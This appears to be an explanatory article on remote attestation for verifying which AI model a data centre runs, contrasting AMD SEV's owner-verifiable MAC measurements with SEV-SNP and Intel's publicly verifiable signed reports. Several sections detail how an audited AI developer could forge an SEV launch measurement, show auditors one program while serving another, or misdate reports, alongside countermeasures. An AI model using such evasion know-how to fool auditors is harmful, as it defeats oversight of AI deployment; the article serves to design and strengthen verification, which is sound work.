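# Directed and undirected remote attestation for verifying AI hardware

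## What is remote attestation, and what makes it directed or undirected?

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a computer gives a distant party checkable evidence of its hardware and software state. The distant party might be a bank's server that rejects machines in an unknown state, or a manufacturer that releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only to devices running the right software. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9334, gives both examples. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, released it as an informational document, not as a standard.

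People working on AI governance have taken up the idea. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could make claims about their own work checkable, described attestation as a way to prove to a remote party that a measurement of a system is authentic. An auditor who wants to know which model a data centre is running usually owns neither the building nor the software and is examining the people who do, so evidence from the chip itself would help. Some systems let anyone check that evidence, but others authenticate it so that only the customer can check it, and then the auditor can do little with it, even if the cryptography is sound.

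### From the chip to the report

The operator of an ordinary computer, the party that physically holds and runs it, can read everything on it. The operating system can read an application's memory, and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones, can read the memory of each. A trusted execution environment (TEE) blocks this access. It is a region of a processor whose code and data the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single application in this way. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) dates SGX to 2015.

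Later designs protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. This confidential virtual machine runs inside a TEE, and the chip encrypts its memory so that the operator can't read it. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that developers no longer have to write special software to use one, which matters for programs as large as those that run AI models. The hypervisor still allocates memory and manages access to devices, but it can observe only ciphertext and the pattern of memory accesses, which encryption does not hide.

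Isolation keeps the operator out, while attestation lets someone elsewhere check that the isolation is on and which code is running inside it. In the essay *Move fast, make shit*, Google engineer deeglaze blames confidential computing's slow start partly on people confusing distinct ideas like these.

The evidence starts from a root of trust, the key and circuitry in a chip on which every later claim about the machine depends. Nothing on the machine produces evidence about the root itself, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), a draft from the industry body that specifies security chips for computers, states that confidence in the root comes from design reviews, factory audits and physical security. Cryptography can only extend that confidence to the rest of the machine.

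Next comes the measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into the TEE. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short value that changes unpredictably if a single bit of the data changes. Since a machine starts in stages, each stage measures the next one before handing over control. Some chips combine the results in one register, by the rule

new value = H(old value, new measurement).

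A later stage can add to this record, but it cannot find a different sequence of additions that leads to the same final value. Red Hat points out in its series on confidential computing that the final value is hard to use alone because every software update changes it, and the number of acceptable values grows rapidly. Careful verifiers therefore also ask for the log of individual measurements, replay it through the same rule, and check that the result matches the value in the register.

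Without some mark of time, an operator could record good evidence today and present it again next year on a compromised machine. So the checking party usually sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the chip includes it in its answer. A matching nonce shows that the chip authenticated the answer after the nonce was sent. Some values in the answer may still be older, since the machine may have taken its measurements at start-up, weeks earlier.

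The chip produces a report containing the measurements, its firmware version numbers and a field of data supplied by the workload, and authenticates the report with a secret key. The supplied data often includes the hash of a public key that the workload has just generated inside the TEE, so the person checking the report can open an encrypted channel that ends inside the same TEE. Without this link, the operator could forward a genuine report from an uncompromised machine and send the user's data to a different one.

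If a chip authenticates its report with a digital signature, the manufacturer's certificate chain identifies the signer. Gloria Z notes that a valid signature by itself proves only that some key signed the hash. The manufacturer therefore certifies each chip's key, usually through an intermediate certificate, in a chain that ends at a root certificate the manufacturer publishes. Anyone who trusts the root can authenticate reports from every chip whose certificate chain leads to it, unless the manufacturer has revoked a certificate in that chain.

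All of this yields an authentic hash, but to interpret it the verifier needs reference values, the measurements it accepts as good. A company that built the software can compute these values itself, while an outsider has to get them from someone else. A match shows only that the machine loaded the expected code. Someone still has to read the source to determine whether that code protects its users or records everything they type. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) adds that attestation certifies what software a device has installed but does not guarantee what the device computes afterwards.

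### Roles and routes

The RATS architecture defines the roles in this exchange. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier checks the evidence against reference values and a policy, then issues an attestation result. Whoever controls the verifier sets that policy. The relying party acts on the result, for instance by releasing a key or by accepting that a developer has kept a commitment. An endorser, normally the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to produce trustworthy evidence, and a reference value provider supplies the reference values.

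One organisation can hold several of these roles. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk for an AI safety audience, notes that the verifier may be a third party's service or one that the user runs. This flexibility is harmless when a cloud customer checks machines for its own purposes, but less so in an audit. If an AI developer operates the attester, publishes the reference values and runs the verifier, an outsider who receives only the verifier's verdict is trusting the developer, regardless of what the chip signed.

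Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to route evidence. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier and gets back an attestation result, which it can then show to multiple relying parties without showing them the evidence. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier of its choosing and gets back the result. The relying party and the verifier may also be the same machine.

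Red Hat prefers the background check for confidential computing, mainly because it lets the relying party withdraw access at any time. Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the AI company's documentation for its encrypted model-hosting service, describes using both the background check and the passport. On AMD hardware, a proxy on the customer's side performs the background check by appraising the evidence directly. On Intel hardware, Intel's Trust Authority service appraises the evidence, and the customer relies on the resulting passport.

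The choice of route affects what the relying party receives, but not who can check the evidence. A passport is a result signed by the verifier, so it can convince anyone who trusts that verifier, even if only the verifier could check the underlying evidence. In a background check, the relying party receives the chip's own evidence, and whether it can do more than forward that evidence depends on how the chip authenticated it.

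### A shared secret or a public key

A chip can authenticate its report with a message authentication code (MAC) or a digital signature. Both stop an outsider from altering the report unnoticed, but they differ in who can be sure the report came from the chip.

Suppose the chip and the workload owner share a secret key k. For a report m, the chip computes a short tag t = MAC(k, m) and sends both to the owner. The owner also computes MAC(k, m) and checks that the result matches t. Producing a matching tag requires k, and the owner knows she did not produce this one, so it came from the chip.

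Now she passes m and t to an auditor, who cannot check the tag without k. If she gives him k, he can confirm that the tag matches, but he learns only that someone who knew k made it. She knew k, so she could have written any report, naming any model, and computed a valid tag for it. With the key, the auditor could do the same, so he cannot convince a court that the report is genuine.

With a signature, the chip holds a private key and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. The chip computes s = Sign(private key, m). Anyone can run Verify(public key, m, s), but the public key does not help them produce new signatures. The owner could not have forged s, so the auditor's check is as reliable as the owner's, and so is a check by anyone who receives the report from the auditor.

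The MAC is enough for a cloud customer who wants to know whether her own virtual machine started correctly, since she has no reason to forge evidence for herself. It fails in an audit because the party being audited can forge the evidence.

Intel's SGX uses both a MAC and a signature for remote attestation. When one SGX enclave (Intel's word for its TEE) proves itself to another on the same processor, its report carries a MAC. For a remote party, a quoting enclave checks that MAC and replaces it with a signature made with the device's private key. SGX needs the signature because the MAC key stays inside the processor. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices*, however, describes remote attestation in which the verifier holds a key agreed in advance and the root of trust may "sign (or MAC)" its measurement. Ménétrey and colleagues' conclusion from SGX that remote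 attestation, unlike local attestation, requires public-key cryptography is therefore too strong as a general statement.

Birkholz and colleagues also let a verifier keep secret symmetric keys as its starting point for trust, but the key store must then be protected against reading as well as tampering. Public keys need protection only against tampering. The extra protection is needed because anyone who reads a symmetric key used to check reports can also use it to forge them, as described above.

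They also allow evidence that carries no authentication of its own and relies on a protected channel between the machine and its verifier. As with a MAC, this evidence can convince only the verifier directly, so the verifier has to vouch to everyone else that it is authentic and fresh.

### Four questions that people merge

Descriptions of attestation often don't distinguish between who can request a report, who can verify it, whether the verifier can convince others, and who is allowed to read it.

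Who can request a report depends on the system's design. In SGX, for example, a remote service sends its challenge to the application, which must pass it to the enclave, so an outsider gets a report only if the software's owner has arranged for it. Policy and encryption determine who can read the report. Reports can reveal that a machine runs firmware with known weaknesses, and Birkholz and colleagues make attesters responsible for sending sensitive evidence only to verifiers they trust.

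Who can read a report has little to do with who can verify it. If a signed report is sent to a single reader over an encrypted channel and that reader leaks it, anyone can still check it. The public cannot check a report authenticated with a MAC, even if its owner publishes it.

Anyone who can verify a signed report can pass it to someone else, who can verify it too. With a MAC, anyone who holds the secret key can verify the report but cannot use it to prove anything to someone without the key. If ten auditors share the key, all ten can verify the report, but none can prove anything to an eleventh person. A nonce lets the party who chose it confirm that a report is recent, but even if the report is signed, a later reader cannot tell when that party chose the nonce. Proving the date to later readers requires a trustworthy timestamp or a marker that many parties received at a known time. The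 RATS architecture calls such markers epoch identifiers, and several verifiers can use them at once.

Directed attestation produces evidence that only one party, normally the workload owner, can verify. That party cannot use the evidence to convince anyone else. Undirected attestation produces evidence that anyone with the report and the manufacturer's public certificates can verify. This evidence is transferable, meaning that its first recipient can pass it on to convince others. The table assumes that the workload owner holds the secret in the directed case.

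| | Workload owner | Outside auditor | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they request a report? | Yes | Only if the owner or operator provides a way | Only if the service offers this to its users |
| Can they verify it? | Yes, in both cases | Directed: no. Undirected: yes | Directed: no. Undirected: yes |
| Can they convince others with it? | Directed: no. Undirected: yes | Directed: no. Undirected: yes |
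| May they read it? | Normally yes | If a contract or the law gives access | Only if somebody publishes it |

In the table, "verify" means confirming that the report is authentic. The auditor and the member of the public still need reference values to interpret the measurement, and undirected attestation does not supply these values.

Someone other than the workload owner, such as a regulator, could in principle hold the secret. The evidence would then convince the regulator but no one else. Directed attestation can also work without a shared secret, with designated-verifier signatures, which use public keys but convince only a chosen recipient.

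### The same distinction under other names

"Directed" and "undirected" are not standard terms. The RATS architecture defines neither, and manuals and standards that draw the distinction use other words. Cryptographers speak of designated and public verification. *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, a manual page for the open-source virtual-machine software QEMU, describes how the owner of a virtual machine, the "guest owner", compares its launch measurement with the contents they expect. Lenovo Press' *Configuring Confidential Computing with AMD SEV-SNP and VMware ESXi 9.0* says that "any third party" can verify the state of a confidential virtual machine under SEV-SNP, AMD's later system.

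Red Hat classifies attestation by the intended recipient of the proof, which may be a user, a workload, a peer, the system software or a whole cluster of machines. This is close to the distinction between directed and undirected attestation, but a proof meant for one user may be checkable by everyone.

The phrase "third party" can be misleading. AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP says that reports let "a third party, such as the guest owner" validate them, so the term includes the customer whose software is running. An auditor reading a vendor's documentation will learn more from which key authenticates the report, and who else holds that key, than from any of these names.

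## How does attestation work when only the workload owner can verify it?

AMD's first confidential virtual machines use directed attestation. AMD first released the specification for Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) in May 2016. An extension, SEV-ES (for "Encrypted State"), also encrypts the processor's register contents whenever a virtual machine returns control to the hypervisor. In both versions, the workload owner receives a launch measurement with a MAC computed using a key she chose.

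AMD's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization API* (2020) divides the work among the owner, the operator's hypervisor and the AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor on the chip that generates and holds the encryption keys. The owner and the secure processor can communicate only through the hypervisor, so the procedure must stay secure even if the hypervisor alters messages or replays old ones.

### Checking the machine and agreeing on keys

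The owner starts by asking for the machine's certificates. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the chip endorsement key. The chip derives this endorsement key from secrets in its fuses. The chip endorsement key signs a platform endorsement key that the firmware generates, which then signs the machine's Diffie-Hellman key. If every signature in this chain is valid, the private half of the Diffie-Hellman key belongs to AMD firmware on a genuine AMD chip.

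The operator's own certificate authority also signs the platform endorsement key. docs.rs' *Attestation*, the documentation of a software library for SEV, explains that this second signature lets the workload owner confirm that the company she expects controls the machine. By default, though, a machine is "self-owned", meaning that the firmware generates the key used for this signature, so the signature doesn't identify a company.

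Next, the owner and the secure processor agree on a secret that the hypervisor can't learn, by Diffie-Hellman exchange. The owner has a private key d₁ and a public key Q₁, and the secure processor has d₂ and Q₂. Each side combines its own private key with the other's public key, and the mathematics gives both the same result:

Z = d₁ · Q₂ = d₂ · Q₁

The hypervisor sees Q₁ and Q₂ go past, but it cannot compute Z without one of the private keys. From Z and a fresh nonce N, both sides derive a master secret, and from the master secret two wrapping keys:

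M = KDF(Z, "sev-master-secret", N)

KEK = KDF(M, "sev-kek")

KIK = KDF(M, "sev-kik")

KDF stands for key derivation function, which turns one secret into others. The owner then generates two more keys at random. The transport encryption key (TEK) encrypts what she sends to the chip, and the transport integrity key (TIK) authenticates messages in both directions. She encrypts the pair with KEK, adds a MAC under KIK, and gives the package to the operator along with N and her public key. The hypervisor passes all of this to the secure processor, which derives the same wrapping keys and unwraps the package.

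The owner also sends a four-byte policy that limits what the hypervisor may do with her virtual machine. For example, one bit forbids debugging, and if it isn't set, the hypervisor can ask the firmware to decrypt the machine's memory. She sends the policy in plain text with a MAC keyed with the TIK, so the hypervisor can read it but cannot change it without being detected.

### The launch measurement

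The owner and the operator have agreed on a boot image in advance. The hypervisor loads it into memory and asks the secure processor to encrypt it, one region at a time. The secure processor hashes each region before encrypting it with a memory key that it generated for this virtual machine alone. Under SEV-ES it also hashes the initial contents of the registers. When the hypervisor asks for the measurement, the secure processor closes the hash, which AMD calls the launch digest (LD), and returns

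measurement = HMAC(0x04 || API_MAJOR || API_MINOR || BUILD || POLICY || LD || MNONCE; TIK)

HMAC is a standard way to build a MAC from a hash function, here SHA-256. The symbol || joins the fields end to end, and the key follows the semicolon.

| Field | Length | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0x04 | 1 byte | Marks the message as a launch measurement. Other messages under the TIK begin with other constants, so a tag for one kind cannot pass as a tag for another |
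| API_MAJOR, API_MINOR | 1 byte each | Give the version of the interface that the secure processor's firmware supports |
| BUILD | 1 byte | Gives the firmware build within that version, so that the owner can refuse a build with a known flaw |
| POLICY | 4 bytes | Shows which policy the firmware is enforcing |
| LD | 32 bytes | Identifies the boot image and, under SEV-ES, the initial register contents |
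| MNONCE | 16 bytes | Makes each measurement different, even for identical images |

The secure processor generates MNONCE and returns it with the measurement. The owner did not choose this nonce, so she relies on the TIK to know that the measurement is recent, and has to generate a new TIK for every launch.

To check the measurement, the owner computes the same HMAC. QEMU explains where she gets the inputs. The hypervisor reports the version numbers, the build and the policy, and a false answer makes the two HMACs differ. She calculates the launch digest herself, as

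LD = SHA-256(virtual firmware || kernel hashes || register contents)

The middle part holds hashes of the operating system's kernel, initial file system and start-up options. It is present only if the hypervisor runs with the right setting. Without it, an owner who accepts the digest has checked little more than the virtual firmware. QEMU also warns against virtual firmware that keeps settings in a non-volatile store, because the digest doesn't cover that store and an operator could tamper with it.

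The launch measurement is a MAC, although AMD and QEMU both describe it as "a signature of the memory contents". An auditor who took "signature" literally would wrongly think he could check it with a public key.

### Releasing the secret

Up to this point the operator has lost nothing by cheating, since it supplied the boot image and can read it. The owner has kept back what she cares about, typically the key to an encrypted disk that holds her programs and data. If the two HMACs match, she encrypts the disk key with the TEK and attaches a second MAC:

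HMAC(0x01 || FLAGS || IV || GUEST_LENGTH || TRANS_LENGTH || DATA || MEASURE; TIK)

DATA is the encrypted secret, and the fields before it describe its format and length. MEASURE is the launch measurement that the owner has just accepted. Suppose the hypervisor kept the owner's original package of keys and used it to start a second virtual machine from a malicious image. The second machine would have the same TIK, and without MEASURE its secure processor would accept the disk key. With MEASURE in the formula, the MAC check fails because the malicious image has a different measurement. The check fails even for a second copy of the owner's image, because that copy has its own MNONCE.

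If the MAC is valid, the secure processor decrypts the secret and writes it into the virtual machine's encrypted memory. The hypervisor can no longer use the launch commands to add unmeasured code, because the firmware stops accepting new regions once it has issued the measurement. The hypervisor then ends the launch, and the secure processor erases the TEK, the TIK and the master secret. The virtual machine starts and unlocks its disk.

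An operator can also launch a virtual machine under SEV with no owner involved. If the hypervisor supplies no owner's certificate, AMD's specification requires the firmware to set both transport keys to all zeros. The memory encryption still works, but anyone can compute an HMAC under a key of zeros, so the measurement from such a launch is worthless as evidence. A machine can therefore run under SEV without anyone having attested it.

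### Showing an auditor the wrong program

Suppose an AI developer has promised an auditor that it will serve a model only through program A, which records dangerous requests, but instead runs program B, which records nothing. The developer is the workload owner and rents SEV machines from a cloud company. Each program is part of its virtual machine's initial file system, so the launch digests, LD(A) and LD(B), differ.

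The developer launches B in the normal way. The chip returns a measurement for LD(B), and the developer confirms it and releases the disk key, with nothing forged so far.

Then the auditor asks for proof. The developer builds the boot image for A on an ordinary computer, calculates LD(A), makes up a 16-byte nonce and computes

HMAC(0x04 || API_MAJOR || API_MINOR || BUILD || POLICY || LD(A) || made-up nonce; TIK)

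The input is 56 bytes long, and any laptop can compute its HMAC in an instant. The developer gives the auditor this HMAC, its inputs, the TIK and the machine's certificates. The auditor recomputes the HMAC, finds that it matches, and confirms that the certificates are genuine, even though no chip ever measured program A.

He might also ask for the developer's Diffie-Hellman private key and the full session record, which would let him derive Z, M and the wrapping keys and confirm that the wrapped package contains the TIK. This doesn't help him either, because the developer made that package and needed only the machine's public key to make it. During a launch, the chip sends back its certificates, a random nonce and the measurement. The certificates are the same for every customer of that machine, and the developer can invent the nonce and calculate the measurement. The developer could therefore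 fabricate a complete and consistent record of a launch on a machine it never rented.

The cloud company might have logged the real measurement, but the auditor would then have to trust the company's records. Many large AI developers also run their own data centres, and there the developer itself would keep the logs. The forgery fails only if the developer doesn't know the TIK, so the auditor, or somebody he trusts, would have to have taken the owner's role at launch.

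### What the owner gets from it

None of this matters to an owner who is worried only about the operator. An operator with a counterfeit machine has no Diffie-Hellman key that chains to AMD's root, so it cannot unwrap the TIK. If the operator swaps the boot image, the owner rejects the resulting measurement and withholds her disk key. If it loosens the policy, the policy's MAC fails to verify. The operator can still refuse to run the virtual machine, but no attestation scheme prevents that.

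The owner has to write the policy carefully, since it governs what happens after her one check. SEV allows a hypervisor to move a running virtual machine to another computer, and she receives no new launch measurement after the move. The sending firmware encrypts the memory for the receiving machine's Diffie-Hellman key, but checks that key's certificates only if the policy requires it. QEMU's sample policy, 0x1, sets only the bit that forbids debugging. Under AMD's rules, firmware following that policy would ignore the receiving machine's certificates, so a dishonest operator could supply its own Diffie-Hellman key and decrypt the memory. The owner can prevent this by setting one more bit, either the one that forbids the move or the one that limits it to genuine SEV machines.

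### Why it was awkward to use

*Unifying Confidential Attestation*, a talk by IBM engineers Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik, describes SEV and SEV-ES as "pre-attestation driven by the host", meaning that attestation happens entirely before the virtual machine boots. The firmware computes a launch measurement only while the hypervisor is loading the image, and it erases the TIK before the first instruction runs. An owner who becomes suspicious later cannot get another launch measurement without shutting the machine down and launching it again. According to QEMU, SEV-ES machines cannot reboot, so every restart already requires a new launch.

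In SEV attestation, the host's hypervisor issues the commands. Linux kernel documentation's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* describes even the injection of the owner's secret as a command the hypervisor uses once the owner has validated the measurement. Software inside the virtual machine has no part in the procedure and gets no evidence it could show its users. A person using a chatbot on an SEV machine therefore can't get proof from the chatbot's server of what the server is running.

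The owner, or a service acting for her, also has to be online for each launch. She can't prepare the key package until she has the physical machine's certificates, so the cloud company must choose the machine first. The virtual machine then waits, loaded but not running, while the measurement is sent to her and she sends back the secret. This is tolerable for a few long-lived servers, but a nuisance for a cloud service that automatically starts and stops thousands of virtual machines and moves them around to balance its load.

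The Google engineer deeglaze writes that cloud platforms found the workflow hard to enable, and that it "wasn't real remote attestation with PKI" (public-key infrastructure). That is slightly unfair, because the owner does rely on AMD's public-key certificates to authenticate the machine. But those certificates don't cover the measurement, so a cloud company that wanted evidence its customers could share had to get it elsewhere. Google's attestation service for SEV machines relies on a virtual security chip provided by the host, which measures the boot components and signs the results with a key issued by Google. Anyone who trusts Google can use that evidence, but it is little use to someone who wanted SEV because they didn't trust the host.

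### The later signed report

In April 2020 AMD added a command to SEV, available from version 0.23 of the interface, that returns a report from the firmware. According to Singh (2020), in *[PATCH] KVM/SVM*, the message proposing Linux support for the command, the hypervisor can request this report while the virtual machine is running, and the report is signed with the platform endorsement key, unlike the launch measurement in both respects.

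The Linux kernel documentation describes the contents as the SHA-256 digest of the memory and register state the hypervisor loaded at launch. AMD's specification is a little inconsistent here, because it lists the launch digest among the values the firmware erases at the end of the launch. Firmware that supports the new command presumably keeps a copy.

Neither document states who can verify the report, but we can infer it from how the report is signed. The hypervisor can export the certificates for the platform endorsement key and the chip endorsement key, and AMD supplies the certificates above them. Anyone with the report and these certificates can check the report, so this is undirected attestation by the definitions used here. The verifier must require the chip endorsement key's signature on the platform key, because the operator's signature on it shows only that the operator claims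 the machine. The developer in the example above could not have forged a signed report for program A, because the private half of the platform key never leaves the firmware's protection.

The report's signature covers 52 bytes: a nonce from whoever requested the report, the launch digest and the policy. Unlike the launch measurement, it doesn't cover the firmware build, so a verifier cannot tell from the report whether the machine has the latest security fixes. The report also has no field for data from the workload, so a verifier cannot tie it to the server he is talking to. The developer could mislead the auditor by running program A on one virtual machine for the audit while serving the public with program B on another. The auditor could choose the nonce to make sure that the report was new, but could not tell whether it described the virtual machine that the public used.

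AMD's successor to these systems, SEV-SNP, lets the virtual machine request a signed report itself and put its own data into it.

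## How does attestation work when any third party can verify it?

AMD introduced SEV-SNP (SNP stands for Secure Nested Paging) in 2021 with its third generation of EPYC server processors. Launching a virtual machine under SEV-SNP involves no Diffie-Hellman exchange with the owner and no TIK, so the owner has no key she could use to forge evidence. AMD's firmware signs the evidence instead, and can do so at any time while the virtual machine is running.

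### How the virtual machine gets a report

As under SEV, the hypervisor loads the boot image page by page, and the firmware measures each page. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, gives the rule in slightly simplified form:

LD := H(LD || page || page metadata)

LD is again the launch digest, and the metadata includes the page's type. As with a measurement register, the final value changes if the hypervisor alters, omits or reorders a page.

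During the launch, the firmware also generates a symmetric key and writes it into the virtual machine's encrypted memory. Only the firmware and the virtual machine know this key, and they use it to exchange messages that the hypervisor carries but can't read. To get a report, software in the virtual machine writes a request containing 64 bytes of its choice, then encrypts and authenticates it with the shared key. The hypervisor passes the encrypted request to the firmware, which assembles the report, signs it and sends it back encrypted with the same key. Each message carries a counter, and according to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the firmware checks that it has increased by exactly one, so the hypervisor can drop a request but can't replay an old one.

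Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) write in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* that this design lets any third party acquire a report at any moment. But as with SGX, a third party can get a report only if the workload owner has arranged for it. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) also lists a command, SNP_HV_REPORT_REQ, which apparently lets the hypervisor request a report, but a third party would then need the operator's cooperation.

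### The main fields

| Field | What it contains | What a stranger needs to ask |
|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | The final launch digest | Does it match the program I was told about? |
| POLICY | Restrictions set at launch, for example on debugging | Could the operator have read the memory through a debugging command? |
| REPORT_DATA | The 64 bytes that the virtual machine supplied | What do these bytes tie the report to? |
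| ID_KEY_DIGEST | The hash of a public key belonging to whoever approved the image | Whose key is this? |
| CHIP_ID | The chip's unique identifier | Does it match the certificate? |
| REPORTED_TCB, COMMITTED_TCB, CURRENT_TCB | Three sets of version numbers for the firmware and microcode | Do these versions include the security fixes I care about? |
| PLATFORM_INFO | Settings of the whole machine, such as whether it encrypts all of its memory | Are these settings acceptable? |
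| MA_REPORT_ID | A link to the report of a "migration agent", if the virtual machine has one | Can the operator move this virtual machine, and under what rules? |

TCB stands for trusted computing base, meaning everything that has to work correctly for the protection to hold. There are three sets of version numbers because an operator can try out new firmware before committing to it. If a machine is running version 3 provisionally but has committed only to version 2, its CURRENT_TCB is 3, its COMMITTED_TCB is 2, and the operator can still go back to version 2. If version 3 fixed a serious flaw, a third party who checked only CURRENT_TCB would overestimate the machine's security. Powell treats CURRENT_TCB as informational and tells verifiers to judge the machine by COMMITTED_TCB.

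The operator can also set REPORTED_TCB lower than the committed version, so that customers who aren't ready for the new version keep seeing the old one. REPORTED_TCB determines which key signs the report.

### The signing key and its certificates

The usual signing key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The chip derives it from a secret unique to that chip and the reported version numbers:

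VCEK = KDF(chip secret, REPORTED_TCB)

A firmware update therefore changes the key, and AMD issues a separate certificate for each version. Suppose a flaw in version 1 let an attacker copy the version 1 key. The attacker could sign a false report listing any COMMITTED_TCB, but the certificate for that key would still be for version 1. A third party should therefore also apply its minimum version to REPORTED_TCB, since it can believe the other fields only if it trusts the key that signed them.

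The alternative is the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which belongs to a cloud company instead of a chip. AMD's key service derives it from a seed that AMD keeps for that company. A VLEK signature shows that the report came from a genuine AMD chip in that company's fleet, while a VCEK signature identifies the individual chip.

Both are ECDSA keys, a common type of key for digital signatures. An intermediate AMD key certifies them, and AMD's root key certifies the intermediate key. If the operator has stored the certificates on the host, the virtual machine can send them with the report. The stranger can also download them from AMD. The stranger can rely on certificates supplied by the operator, provided that the stranger got the root certificate from AMD.

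### What a stranger has to check

Suppose the AI developer from the previous section now rents SEV-SNP machines and sends an auditor a report for program A. The auditor has never dealt with the cloud company and took no part in the launch. He has to:

1. follow the certificates up to AMD's root and make sure that AMD hasn't revoked any of them;
2. check the report's signature, and check that the version numbers in the report (and the chip identifier, for a VCEK) match the certificate;
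3. reject the report if REPORTED_TCB or COMMITTED_TCB is older than the last important fix;
4. read the policy, above all for debugging and migration;
5. compare MEASUREMENT with a value that he has calculated from the program's source code or obtained from someone he trusts;
6. work out when the chip made the report;
7. work out whether the report describes the server that the public uses.

Software can do the first two steps using only AMD's certificates. For the other five, the auditor needs information from elsewhere or has to make a judgement. An auditor who stops after step 2 knows only that some genuine AMD chip ran some code at some point.

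Powell wrote his list of checks for the owner of the virtual machine, and one of them works differently for an outside auditor. An owner can give the firmware an "ID block", which contains the expected measurement, the policy and a name for the image, all signed with her identity key. The firmware won't launch the virtual machine if the signature is invalid or the measurement differs, and it puts the hash of her public key in ID_KEY_DIGEST. Powell's question for this field is "Is this you?" The owner can answer that easily, but an auditor has to know the developer's public key already, for example because the developer has published it. If he does, the field shows him that someone with the developer's key approved this exact image, so the developer can't easily blame the cloud company for launching the wrong program. But the ID block is optional, and a report without one can still be genuine.

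### Tying a connection to the report

The developer can no longer forge a report for program A, but it could still run A for the audit while serving the public with program B. This trick defeated the older SEV's signed report, but the auditor can use SEV-SNP's 64 bytes to catch it.

When program A starts, it generates a key pair inside the virtual machine: a private key sk, which never leaves, and a public key pk. It then requests a report with

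REPORT_DATA = SHA-512(pk)

A user who connects to the server receives pk and the report. She makes the checks above, hashes pk with SHA-512 (which outputs exactly 64 bytes), and compares the result with REPORT_DATA. During the connection, the server must also prove that it holds sk, as any secure web server does for its own key. If all of this succeeds, her encrypted connection ends inside the virtual machine that the report describes.

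Program B can copy A's report and public key, since neither is secret, but it can't complete the connection without sk. It could forward the whole connection to A, but then A would be the program that answers her. However, if A accepts its private key from outside or can export it, B can have a copy too. And if A is written to decrypt a question and pass it on to B, it will still have the right measurement and a valid report. Someone has to read A's source code to rule out both problems.

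This protects only the people who make the comparison. Ordinary web browsers don't check SEV-SNP reports, so most visitors to a chatbot would never notice that B was answering them. Because the report is undirected, an auditor can partly make up for this by connecting to the public website from several places, as an ordinary visitor would, and checking each time that the hash of the website's key matches the one in the report. A developer could still send selected visitors to B with a different key, but would risk one of them recording that key.

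### Intel's two routes

Intel has changed who checks a report. Intel calls a report meant for a remote party a "quote". The quoting enclave used to sign each quote with Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a scheme that hid which processor had signed, and then encrypted the signature so that only Intel could read it. So a customer had to send each quote to Intel's attestation service, which checked it and returned a signed verdict.

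By the definitions used here, an EPID quote was directed at Intel, the only party that could verify it. Intel's verdict was transferable because anyone could check Intel's signature on it. An auditor who relied on the verdict had to trust Intel both to have built the processor properly and to have judged the quote honestly.

In the newer scheme, the quoting enclave signs with an ordinary ECDSA key, and the certificates lead to Intel's root, much as AMD's lead to AMD's root. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* describes ECDSA as the only type of remote attestation that SGX now supports, and the EPID service as discontinued. Intel still publishes the certificates, the revocation lists and the information about which firmware versions are up to date. Other companies can use these to build their own verification services, which Intel recommends for anyone who wants to keep attestation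 decisions in-house or avoid depending on a single point of verification. Customers no longer have to use Intel's verification service, but those who would rather not build their own can use Intel Trust Authority, as Cohere does.

Now that Intel's EPID service is gone, nobody can check an old EPID quote that a company stored without the verdict. Anyone who has the certificates can still check an old ECDSA quote or SEV-SNP report, so an auditor who collects one should store it with the certificates and the revocation lists from that day.

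### When did the chip make the report?

A valid signature doesn't expire, and none of the fields in the table above is a date. Suppose the developer promised to run program A from 1 March 2026. The developer sends the auditor a report on 10 September, along with a nonce that it claims to have drawn on 3 March. REPORT_DATA contains a hash of the nonce and the public key, and the signature is valid.

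The nonce proves that the report is recent only to whoever drew it, and here that is the developer under audit. The auditor therefore can't rule out that the report is older or newer than the developer claims. The chip might have signed it in January, before the developer switched to program B, and the developer might have lied about when it drew the nonce. Or the developer might have run B all summer, launched A on 9 September, and given A a number that the developer now calls the March nonce. If AMD first released the firmware version in the report on 20 February, the auditor knows that the report isn't from January, but this test is crude and can't rule out that the report is newer than claimed.

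*Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft that builds on the RATS architecture, compares three ways to deliver fresh evidence. In the draft, a "handle" is any outside value included in the evidence to show that it is fresh, whether a nonce or a marker for a period of time.

In challenge and response, the verifier generates the nonce himself. Suppose the auditor sends one at 14:00 on 10 September and receives a report containing it two seconds later. He knows that the chip signed the report after 14:00 and that A was running that afternoon, but he has learned nothing about March. If he had sent his nonce on 3 March, he would know what was running that day, but a regulator who opened his file in September would have to take his word for when he generated it.

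In the uni-directional model, a trusted third party called the handle distributor issues the handles, which are signed timestamps. Each machine puts the latest handle in its evidence and sends the evidence out without waiting for a request. If the distributor issues a handle every midnight, nobody else could have known the 3 March handle in advance, because they cannot produce the distributor's signature. Evidence that contains this handle must therefore date from 3 March or later, and the regulator can confirm this in September without trusting the developer or the auditor.

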